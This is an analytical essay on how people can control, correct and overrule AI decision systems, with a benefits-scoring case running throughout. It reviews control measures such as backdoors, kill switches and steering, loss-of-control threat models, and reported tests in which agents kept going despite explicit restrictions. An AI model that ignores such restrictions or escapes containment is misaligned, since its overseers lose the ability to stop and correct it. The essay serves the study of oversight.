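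Explanations may change outcomes indirectly. For example, if every letter has to give the reasons, staff may start checking addresses before they open an investigation. But this works only because the staff can change the records.

### No system presumed trustworthy

An authority might try to control an AI system without explaining it, if explanations do not bring control. Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Controllable AI* as an alternative to "trustworthy AI", the approach of NIST and an expert group set up by the EU. Both bodies list requirements that a trustworthy system should meet, including transparency. Kieseberg and colleagues doubt that real systems can meet them all. They also expect competition to stop companies from giving up powerful models for weaker ones they can explain.

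Controllable AI starts from the assumption that no AI system should be considered trustworthy. Whoever runs a system must be able to detect when it fails, and then either fix it or remove the AI component. Under this approach, explainability is one way to achieve control, not a requirement in itself.

In their example of cancer detection, they would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy for explainability. If accuracy means the share of cancers found, the explainable system would miss 100 more cancers for every 1,000 patients with the disease, which few people would accept. But the ten points are hypothetical, and the Broward County study found almost no difference in accuracy between readable and unreadable models for predicting rearrest. The example applies much better to medical images than to benefit files.

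Kieseberg and colleagues describe three ways to detect a loss of control:

- An explanation of the system's decisions, where one is possible, often makes the failure obvious. They consider this one of the most powerful methods.
- *Sanity checks* set limits that no correct result can cross. A diagnosis of testicular cancer in a biological woman, for example, must be wrong.
- A *corrective model* learns from different data that overlap in content with the original data. It may be simpler and less exact, but it shows roughly where the main system's results should lie.

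They also describe other ways to regain control. "Divine rules" are separate rules that overrule the system or steer its training, for example when the mathematically best solution is unethical. Developers can also train a model to avoid defined "non-goals", or deliberately bias it to make some results less likely or impossible. A "destructive backdoor", suggested for military and similar uses, lets someone shut the system down. Fail-safes and "logic bombs" reset or shut down the system automatically when certain events occur inside it. All these methods require good records of which decisions the AI made, where other processes intervened, and which data the system was using at the time.

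In a later article, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger reduce controllability to noticing when a system deviates too far from its target behaviour and recalibrating it or shutting it down. They compare this to digestion, which scientists don't fully understand, although most people notice when something has gone badly wrong. They also recommend keeping a non-AI alternative ready and planning for failure from the start instead of adding controls to a finished product.

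Suppose the benefits office keeps its old table as a corrective model for the neural network. If the network gives 70 to someone who scores 10 on the table, staff will look into it. But both models take Ms A's address from the same database, so both give her 70 and nobody notices the mistake. A second source of addresses, such as tax records, would probably expose it. The comparison with digestion also fails here. A person with a bad stomach feels the pain, but the office sees only an ordinary 70 while Ms A bears the harm. Unless she has a way to complain, the office may never find the mistake.

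Kieseberg and colleagues present their paper as a starting point for discussion and do not test the methods. They acknowledge that backdoors weaken security and that deliberate bias raises ethical problems.

### Meaningful human control

The older idea of *meaningful human control* makes stronger demands. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) apply these conditions to AI more widely in *Meaningful human control*.

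*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. Whether Ms A really moved is a relevant reason for or against investigating her, but her score depends on the address in the database. If the clerk enters the wrong address, the score reflects that error instead of whether she moved. The system would track the right reason if she could have the entry corrected by showing her lease, and the office could allow this without making the network readable.

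*Tracing* means that the system's behaviour and possible effects lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. This conflicts with Kieseberg's approach, in which nobody has to understand how the system reaches its results. The extent of the conflict depends on what counts as "proper" understanding. A manager who knows the network's error rates and limits might qualify, even if she couldn't explain any of its scores.

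Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties for designers. First, the situations in which the system may operate should be explicit, and people should be free to conclude that some uses of AI are unacceptable. Second, the people and the software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. Third, people should have enough authority to meet their responsibilities and enough ability to exercise that authority. Fourth, people should be able to trace every outcome to particular human decisions, made by people who knew they were responsible.

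They illustrate the rule about responsibility with an employer that uses software to score video interviews. The employer sets the pass mark, but nobody tells it how the software calculates the scores, and the candidates don't see theirs. A manager who has the final say but just signs off the software's recommendations has authority without ability. If the benefits office's rules forbid a caseworker to stop Ms A's investigation and the office then blames him for it, he has responsibility without authority.

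Liu and Xu report that the term has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Tracking, for example, requires someone to decide which reasons are relevant, and the office and Ms A may disagree.

### Controllability as a requirement of its own

Several recent works treat controllability as a separate requirement for AI systems. Liu and Xu call it a "prerequisite" and match the degree of human control to the risk. They would let software decide routine matters alone, require human supervision for moderately risky ones, and limit software to assisting people when the risk is high. They also insist that human decisions take effect. If a doctor rejects an AI diagnosis, the system must let the doctor correct it and then use the correction. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also treats human controllability as a principle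 in its own right, and extends it beyond individual users to regulators and audits.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define a controllable system as one that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs, and that works normally when nobody intervenes. They compare controllability with *alignment*, which means training a model to follow human preferences and safety rules. An aligned model usually behaves well but may not stop when told to. In their tests, AI agents often carried on with a task despite an explicit restriction.

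They break controllability down into five properties. *Authority* means that higher-priority instructions override lower-priority ones. *Interruptibility* means that the system stops in time. *Runtime enforceability* means that controls constrain the system while it runs, rather than only influencing its training. *Persistence* means that a control keeps working over a long task, and *auditability* means that people can use logs to inspect what happened.

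Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that carry out many steps by themselves, but persistence also matters for a simple score. Suppose the caseworker takes Ms A off the list on Monday. That night the software scores every file again, and on Tuesday she is back on the list with 70 points, so the caseworker's control did not persist.

### Control without understanding

Barbosa and Barbosa (2020) argue in *You should not control what you do not understand* that giving people control over a model they don't understand is dangerous. These users have to learn by trial and error. That is fine in a tutorial, or where they can undo a mistake, but AI models may be too complex or unpredictable to learn this way. Users also rarely know what data the developers trained the model on, so they can't foresee how it will behave in new situations. Their mistakes can do more harm when the task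 is more important. The paper is short and conceptual, with no experiment of its own, but its reasoning is plausible.

A similar worry comes from safety engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives examples in which a controller with an incomplete picture of a system sees an apparent fault and forces a correction that increases the danger.

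At the benefits office, the manager might hear about the faulty address records and ask the vendor to remove addresses from the neural network's inputs and retrain it. If the files also show how long each applicant has had the same landlord, the new network may use this to pick out recent movers. People who moved would then still get high scores, while the manager would believe she had solved the problem. With the four-line table, she could see exactly what would remain after removing the address.

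People often control things they can't explain. A train passenger can pull the emergency brake without knowing how the engine works, and a caseworker who has seen Ms A's lease can overrule her score of 70 without knowing anything about neural networks. He needs to know about Ms A and what the override button does. For controls of this kind, ISO/IEC's remark that controllability can be important where full explainability isn't achievable makes sense.

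This reply is convincing about the power to stop or overrule a system, but less convincing about knowing when to use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. They may have a working stop button but see no reason to press it. Oversight can also fail because there are too many cases to review. If one caseworker can review only 20 of the office's 500 investigations, the other 480 go ahead unchecked, however well he understands the model.

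Even stopping an AI system requires some understanding of the systems connected to it. If the payment software waits for a score before it releases money, switching off the scoring could leave every applicant unpaid. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) distinguishes understanding an AI system from understanding the controls around it, and warns that understanding the controls may also be insufficient. It cites evidence that advanced systems may break out of the isolated environments meant to contain them. A benefits-scoring system won't do that, so its operators can rely on the off switch with more confidence.

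Barbosa and Barbosa themselves separate control over outcomes from control over the model, and think control over the model needs better explanations. This distinction resolves much of the dispute, because Kieseberg and colleagues mostly want to detect bad results and stop or overrule the system, while the danger in the manager's case comes from trying to repair a model she cannot understand.

### More control for whom?

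*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control is relative to a person or group, and one party can have control of a situation where another has lost it. Ms A's goal is to keep receiving the money she lives on and the office's is to find incorrect claims, so a change that helps the office may hurt her.

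For example, the vendor could add a setting that lets the manager choose a different threshold for each district, which would give the office finer control. Just before an election, the manager could lower the threshold to 30 in one district, putting everyone there who has recently moved under investigation, including people whose papers were on time. Applicants in that district would have less control over their income than under a single fixed threshold. A published rule that the office cannot quickly change at least lets applicants predict how the office will treat them.

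The power to overrule a single result can also be used well or badly. The caseworker who can take Ms A off the list can probably add someone else who scored 20. Kieseberg's deliberate bias could correct a disadvantage or protect the manager's friends, and anyone who learns how to open a backdoor can use it. *Beyond control will to power in AI* argues that the real danger is control by people whose motives may not match the public interest. That seems too sweeping a claim about all AI, since some agents ignored restrictions in Li and colleagues' tests, but it fits a score that works exactly as the office intends.

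Giving applicants all the control would not work either. If they could edit their own records, some with incorrect claims would delete the signs of risk. Ms A needs a way to make someone look at her evidence, and a log of changes that the person making them cannot erase. Li and colleagues mention the question of who may interrupt or override a system as a governance challenge, but leave it open.

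### Which controls need a readable model

To decide whether to use a system, the authority needs to know how often the system is wrong, for whom, and what would replace it. It can make this decision without reading the model. The manager needs similar information to set the threshold, and can get it by counting how many people score above each possible value and checking how many of their claims turned out to be incorrect.

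Correcting a record requires a little more. Ms A has to know which facts about her went into the score and what the office has recorded for each, but not how the model combines them. A list of inputs would have been enough for her to spot the wrong address. If there are hundreds of inputs, she can use a checked counterfactual to see which corrections are worth the effort.

Overruling a result only sometimes requires knowing how the network produced it. The lease is reason enough to stop Ms A's investigation, whatever the network did. But suppose another applicant's score is 35, just below the threshold, and the caseworker considers investigating him anyway because his papers were late. If the score already includes the late papers, the caseworker would be counting them twice. To weigh the score against his own knowledge, the caseworker has to know which factors it already includes and roughly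 how much each contributes.

Changing the scoring rule is the only kind of control that clearly calls for an interpretable model. One change can affect thousands of people, so the developer should be able to predict how it will affect their scores. With the table, the developer can work out the new score for every kind of applicant before making a change. A developer who retrains a network can test it on thousands of files, but those tests show only how it scores similar files. Researchers have developed ways to edit or steer a network that nobody can fully interpret. If the effects of these methods turn out to be predictable enough, even changing the scoring rule might not require full interpretability.

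## Techniques for correcting a model

Premise (4) requires systems that people can correct as well as read, and a correction is only useful if the person making it can predict its effect. Developers have four main techniques. They can edit a readable model directly, build a network that predicts named concepts which a person can overwrite, let users correct the model's explanations and train on those corrections, or steer a language model by changing its internal activity or its instructions.

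### Measuring a correction

A good correction changes what the user wanted to change and nothing else. In *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations*, Tan, Ge and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into two measures for systems that recommend films or businesses. Their program shows users which past actions led to a recommendation and lets them revoke those actions. *Complexity* is the share of past actions that a user has to revoke to remove an unwanted item. *Accuracy* measures how closely the items that disappear match the items the user wanted gone. It is the number of items in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

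Suppose faulty address records have put 50 people on the benefits office's investigation list, and the vendor changes the model to clear them. The change removes 60 people from the list, including 45 of the 50. Dividing the 45 people in both groups by the 65 in at least one gives an accuracy of 69 per cent. This measure ignores anyone who joins the list. If the office always investigates 500 applicants, 60 others replace those removed, and most of the replacements may be honest.

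Tan and colleagues' revoke button also turns an explanation into a control by showing users which actions matter and letting them undo those actions. An authority can't copy this directly, because Ms A should be able to remove a false address but not a true one that raises her score.

### Editing a readable model

The developer of a readable model can change a rule, a point value or part of a curve and work out the effect before anyone uses the new version. For example, the CORELS rule list for rearrest predicts "arrest" for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A developer could remove this anomaly by changing the age range in rule 2 from "21 to 23" to "18 to 23". Rule 1 already predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, and rule 3 does so for anyone with more than three prior offences, so the edit would change the prediction to "arrest"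 only for women aged 18 to 20 with two or three prior offences.

The developer knows whose prediction will change, but not whether the new predictions are better. CORELS found the list with the best balance of errors and size, so if the wider age range was among its candidate conditions, the edited list can't make fewer mistakes on the past cases. The edit also removes the anomaly by treating more young women as likely to be arrested. Restricting rule 2 to men would remove it by treating fewer young women that way. Someone has to choose between the two edits, and can at least see in the list what each would change.

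A developer can also impose a general condition, called a *monotonic constraint*, under which the score may never fall as a given input rises (or never rise, for an input such as age). Suppose the office uses an additive model whose curve for late papers gives 10 points for one late paper, 25 for two and 15 for three or more. The drop at the end looks like an accident, since only 10 past applicants had three or more late papers and 90 had two. A standard procedure, isotonic regression, merges neighbouring values that break the constraint and gives them their weighted average:

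(90 × 25 + 10 × 15) / 100 = 24.

The constraint takes one point from applicants with two late papers and adds nine to those with three or more. This is sensible if the drop in score at three late papers was due to chance. But the office may assign an adviser to check the claims of anyone who is late three times. The drop would then be real, and the constraint would add nine points to the scores of people whose claims are unusually reliable.

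Flattening the curve for address changes may not be enough, because years with the same landlord can still reveal who moved recently, as in the retrained network described earlier. In an additive model, the developer can see the landlord curve and flatten it too. But retraining the model without address changes may make the landlord curve steeper to compensate.

### Concepts that a person can correct

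Readable models work best on data in tables. For images and documents, developers can put a readable stage in the middle of a network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. The first part of such a model, g, turns the input x into a set of named concepts. The second part, f, uses only those concepts, so the prediction is f(g(x)).

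The earlier suggestion, in which a language model reads Ms A's documents to supply the inputs for the four-line table, has the same form, with the language model as g and the table as f. A caseworker who has seen Ms A's lease can change "recent move" to "no", which lowers her score to 20.

Developers can train the two parts separately, with f learning from the true concepts, or one after the other, with f learning from g's predictions. In *joint* training, they train both at once and minimise

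error in the prediction + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. All three methods need training data in which someone has labelled the concepts, which can be expensive.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the x-rays, the model predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The jointly trained model had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. For the birds, the model predicted 112 attributes and then one of 200 species. The readable stage reduced accuracy on this task, and the jointly trained model misidentified the species in 19.9 per cent of photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

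They then simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also improved substantially, but only after the researchers corrected several groups of related attributes, such as those for wing colour. They chose the groups in random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

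The x-ray task suits this technique unusually well because radiologists use the same concepts to grade arthritis. Correcting a concept therefore brings the prediction closer to the grade almost by definition. There is no comparable list of concepts that determines whether a benefit claim is honest or whether someone will be rearrested.

Correcting the concepts can also slightly increase a model's error, as it did when Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the x-rays, so that the concepts counted for very little in training. The model's "bone spur" number no longer meant quite what a radiologist means by a bone spur. The separately trained model did best when the expert corrected all ten concepts, but slightly worse than the others when nobody corrected anything.

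### Hidden information and the number of corrections

Later researchers have studied a related fault, *concept leakage*, in which the concept values carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose g gives "recent move" a value of 0.91 for some applicants and 0.93 for others, and the difference depends on their nationality. A caseworker would take both numbers to mean "probably moved", but f may have learned to treat them differently. When the caseworker replaces 0.93 with 1, the correction also deletes the hidden information, and f receives a value unlike those it learned from. The result may then change for a reason unrelated to the move.

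The remedy in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) is to penalise the model during training for passing unnecessary information through its concepts. On the bird photographs, the accuracy of these models rose steadily with each additional group of concepts corrected. This is encouraging, but these corrections too were simulated with the true values, and a tired caseworker will sometimes replace a correct value with a wrong one.

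How many corrections a model needs depends on which concepts the person checks first. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) proposes and compares several methods of intervention, but according to *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the field still lacked a principled approach. An office with 500 investigations that has to check two concepts in each file has to make 1,000 checks, and Ms A's lease helps her only if one of those concepts is about her address.

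### Learning from corrected explanations

Instead of correcting a case, a user can correct the model's reasons and let the model learn from this. The system shows a prediction with an explanation, and the user marks any input that should not have counted. One way to train on this feedback is to add copies of the case in which the marked input varies but the right answer stays the same. Another is to minimise

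error on past cases + λ × Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

where the sum covers the marked inputs and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for input i. The second term is a penalty for reacting to those inputs.

The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME shows why such repairs are hard to judge. Removing misleading words made it more accurate on websites but less accurate on the original newsgroup test, where those words did help it classify messages. An authority that judged the repair by the original test data would have rejected it.

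*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes a system that lets users correct the training data instead of the explanation. A dashboard shows healthcare experts how a model predicts diabetes, using SHAP values, decision rules and charts of the data. The experts can exclude an input, limit its range or accept automatic repairs. The system then retrains the model and shows the change in accuracy. In three studies with 174 healthcare experts, those with more experience were more confident and effective when they made the changes by hand. The researchers' summary gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how much the experts improved the model.

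Users who correct a model through its explanations can mark only what the explanations show. If Ms A's letter omits the caseworker's remark that she "seems the type", nobody will mark it as irrelevant. The model can also learn to produce a better explanation without changing its behaviour. Suppose the office marks the change of address as irrelevant and trains with the gradient penalty. The address input is always 0 or 1. A network's output can be flat near 0 and near 1, which makes the penalty zero, but rise steeply in between, so that Ms A still scores 70 with the address change and 20 without it. An explanation based on gradients would then give the address no weight, but running her file with the input changed would reveal the failure.

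### Steering from the inside

For each piece of text a language model processes, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. In *activation steering*, a developer changes these numbers while the model runs. The most common method averages the activations for texts that show some quality, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and calls the difference v the steering vector. The model then continues with

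h′ = h + αv

in place of its own activations h. The number α sets the strength. The parameters stay the same, so the developer can switch the steering off.

This seems to offer what premise (4) needs for language models, which is a way to find a concept inside the network and turn it up or down. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested whether methods that claim to reveal such concepts can also control them. They put four methods into one common procedure, which translates the activations into readable features, changes one feature and translates the result back:

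- The *logit lens* converts activations into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary.
- The *tuned lens* does the same after a learned adjustment.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. People or language models label the features afterwards.
- A *linear probe* is a small classifier that learns to detect one concept in the activations.

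For comparison, the researchers also tried steering vectors and simply asking the model to write about the topic. They tested four models, from GPT2-small to Llama3-8b, although some methods were not available for every model. The tests used ten simple topics, including coffee, chess, snow and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke.

Their first measure, the *intervention success rate*, is how often the topic appears in the text after the researchers turn up its feature. The second is the trade-off between success and *coherence*. Text is coherent if it is grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Another language model rated coherence, and its ratings mostly agreed with those of people who rated 100 outputs from each model without knowing their source, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.94.

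Stronger interventions succeeded more often but damaged the text. At high strength, one model gave its favourite song as "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" and kept repeating the word. The two lenses were the best internal methods, succeeding about 50 to 60 per cent of the time while keeping coherence within one point of its normal level. Yet every internal method did worse than plain prompting. Prompting also generally did better in tests with religious language, gendered language and answering in French, and no internal method worked consistently across models and topics.

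These tests were easy. Getting a model to mention yoga is far simpler than getting it to ignore an applicant's nationality, and the researchers chose topics they knew had labelled features. They describe their results as a kind of upper bound on what the methods can do.

### Tests since 2025

A larger benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), soon confirmed the main result. It tested 500 concepts on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. It used AUC to measure how well each method detected a concept, and scored steering from 0 to 2. The steering score combines ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and is zero if any of them is zero.

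| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages (steering vector) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Wu and colleagues also selected the autoencoder features that detected each concept best. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

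Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features using post tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With better labels, the features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model with little compute, but still not as well as prompting. This is an improvement, but the researchers kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, so they chose topics that suited their features. A welfare office would start with a problem, such as prejudice against recent movers, and may find no feature that matches it.

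They also point out that language models learn to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat. That may excuse the weaker results of internal methods in research, but an office that needs a correction to work has no reason to make allowances for them.

The results also depend on the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering vectors with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale of 0 to 100, steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) but much lower for imitating public figures (51.4 to 89.1). Across all behaviours, the relevance of the answers fell to 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were only prompted. The vectors were also hard to judge in advance, so a developer has to test each correction. The size of the gap between examples with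 and without a behaviour had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how well steering worked.

Prompting does better in most of these comparisons, but its effects aren't fully predictable either. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about invented characters. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training alone, the models showed neither behaviour. But after further training only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began to discourage friendships. Across three characters and both models, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers.

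An instruction could have the same effect. When system prompts asked only for the harmless behaviour, the other behaviour appeared in 45 to 56 per cent of answers, and never in a model that hadn't seen the documents. Training on similar but different behaviours produced it in at most 10 per cent of answers, so a developer who tested only those might have missed it. The study shows that an office could tell a language model to be strict about late paperwork and also get other habits of strict officials. However, the researchers planted the links between behaviours deliberately, and the study doesn't show how common such links are in ordinary models.

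### Intervention as a test of an explanation

Bhalla and colleagues' probes detected every topic with 100 per cent accuracy in both training and test examples, but they were poor at steering. Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, just as a car's temperature gauge shows how hot the engine is, but moving the needle doesn't cool it.

In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues trained one network to predict the species and the attributes side by side. It misidentified the species 16.2 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of all their models, and it also listed each bird's attributes. But the network didn't use that list to predict the species, so correcting an attribute didn't change the species prediction. Someone who saw only the outputs could easily have mistaken the attributes for the reasons behind the prediction.

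This suggests a test for any explanation of what a model relies on. If the network gives Ms A a score of 70 because of a feature that represents "recent move", turning that feature down should lower her score. If the score stays the same, the explanation is in doubt, although the intervention may have been too weak or the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Checked counterfactuals already pass this kind of test for changes to inputs.

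Passing the test is good evidence but not proof. Bhalla and colleagues compared the directions in which different methods moved the activations for the same topic, and found that the sparse autoencoders and the lenses moved them in almost unrelated directions, even when both succeeded. At least one of these interventions must therefore have worked by a different route from the one the other method identified. Ms A wants to know whether a feature produced the original answer, but a successful intervention shows only that the feature *can* change the output.

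The test is also useful when nobody needs the explanation. Before relying on a correction, an office can list the people whose results should change, try the correction on old files, and compare the actual changes with the list.

### What remains unproven for real cases

None of these experiments involved a welfare office or a court correcting a system it used on real people. The experts who corrected the models on x-rays and birds were simulated and always right. Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with their model might do better than either alone, but say that showing this would require more careful human studies. Most of the steering tests used models with nine billion parameters or fewer. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which a vendor may refuse to give.

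These studies also do not show how long a correction lasts. An edit to the benefits table stays in place until someone changes it again. A steering vector is made for one version of one model, so after an update the office would have to make a new vector and repeat its tests. Even an instruction that worked last year may have different side effects in a new model trained on different documents.

The evidence for the second half of premise (4) is therefore uneven. When developers correct a small readable model, they can calculate the effect on every score and need to test only the effect on accuracy. Concept bottlenecks give them some of this control over models that process images and documents, provided people agree on the concepts and the model uses each concept as its name suggests. Developers can often change a language model's behaviour, but they can't yet reliably predict what else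 will change.

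## Whether people overrule the system when they should

Many authorities respond to the demand for control by having a person make the decision after seeing the system's score. Busuioc (2020) reports in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that public bodies mostly use algorithms to inform human decisions and seldom let them decide alone. If a caseworker can take Ms A off the investigation list, the benefits office can claim that it meets the second requirement of premise (1), a way to get errors corrected. But this power helps her only if the caseworker uses it when the system is wrong.

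### Four possible outcomes

An *override* is a human decision to depart from a system's result in a single case. People should follow the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Rejecting right advice is *underreliance*, and following wrong advice is *overreliance*. A common cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output despite other evidence that should have led one to reject it. A caseworker who accepts Ms A's score of 70 with her lease on his desk shows automation bias, but one who has never seen the lease may just lack the evidence to reject the score.

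Suppose two caseworkers each review the 500 people the office's black box picked out. As before, 150 of them have incorrect claims, so the advice to investigate is right for them and wrong for the other 350. Each caseworker takes 100 people off the list. The first chooses them at random, and the second chooses them by checking documents.

| Outcome | Picks at random | Checks documents |
|---|---|---|
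| Right advice followed | 120 | 145 |
| Right advice rejected | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong advice followed | 280 | 255 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 70 | 95 |

Two caseworkers each have an override rate of 20 per cent. The first rejects 20 per cent of the wrong advice and 20 per cent of the right advice, so he shortens the list of recommendations without reducing the share that are wrong. The second rejects 27 per cent of the wrong advice and 3 per cent of the right advice. The gap between the two rejection rates, not the override rate, shows whether someone can tell good advice from bad. A caseworker who tossed a coin over every file would overrule the system half the time. A low override rate doesn't prove automation bias either, because a careful person will rarely overrule a system that is rarely wrong.

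A real office would struggle to fill in this table. It doesn't investigate the people its staff take off the list, so it never learns which of them had incorrect claims. It could investigate a small random sample of them, although that means troubling some people a caseworker has already cleared. Staff also review only the 500 people on the list. The other 150 incorrect claims are among the 9,500 people nobody reviews, so staff can't catch them by overriding the system.

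### Spotting the mistakes of a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people find a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Most people also saw the predictions of a linear model, which used either two of the facts or all eight. Some of them could also see how much the model added for each bathroom or square foot. A comparison group had no model. For ordinary apartments, the two models' rounded predictions were identical, so only the presentation differed.

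The participants practised on ten apartments whose real prices they learned, then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions for these two were much too high.

People who could see inside the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, which made it the most interpretable version by the test of simulatability. But they didn't follow it significantly more closely than other people followed the eight-input black box, even though most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions. Seeing inside a model also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. When a model set too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see inside it stayed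 closer to that price than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results.

For the other odd apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the readable and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates departed from the model's, perhaps because the apartment was not strange enough. People with no model estimated its price better than people who had one, probably because seeing the model's prediction pulled estimates towards it, an effect called *anchoring*.

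The last two experiments suggest why the readable models did harm. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. Those who then saw a readable one corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out an apartment's unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of the readable models essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra detail had probably overloaded people, who then overlooked the unusual combination.

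A benefits office could adopt both remedies by having caseworkers write down their own view of a file before they see the score, and by flagging unusual files on the screen. But the flags would catch only the kinds of oddity that somebody had thought of in advance, so none would have appeared for Ms A, whose false address looks just like a true one.

These participants were members of the public with nothing at stake and no evidence from outside the file, such as a lease. They also used the model for one case at a time, whereas the engineers in New York who found faults in the manhole data read a model during development to see whether its general behaviour made sense. So the experiments don't refute Rudin's case for readable models, but they do count against the assumption that a caseworker who can read the model will be a better check on it.

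### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Explanations can help people spot bad advice, but they can also make it more convincing. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised, and found that explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether or not it was right. In a 2023 study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

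These results are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to check. A caseworker who reads "The main reason is a recent change of address" knows to look at the lease, which takes a minute. A chart that divides the score among thirty inputs gives him nothing to compare with evidence outside the file, and he may take its precision as a sign of quality.

Practice may not make people much better at overruling a system when they should. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after being told how it worked. They conclude that authorities should have to test whether human oversight works instead of assuming that it does.

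The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The paper reports 370 comparisons from these experiments as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

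People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), which is what caseworkers and judges mostly do.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either (0.46). When the AI alone beat the people, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

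| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell when the AI has misclassified one.

In Dressel and Farid's study, people predicted rearrest a little less accurately than the COMPAS software did. If the pattern holds in court, a judge who has only the information the software uses will tend to make its predictions worse by adjusting them. This may not apply to a judge who has heard from witnesses, a situation the experiments rarely reproduce.

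Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should therefore pay less attention to both. That may go too far, because the results varied enormously between experiments, and explanations can help in some tasks and do harm in others even when their average effect is near zero. The researchers also had too few studies to test, for example, whether the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI. Their finding still rules out the view that adding an explanation will generally make a caseworker a reliable check on the AI.

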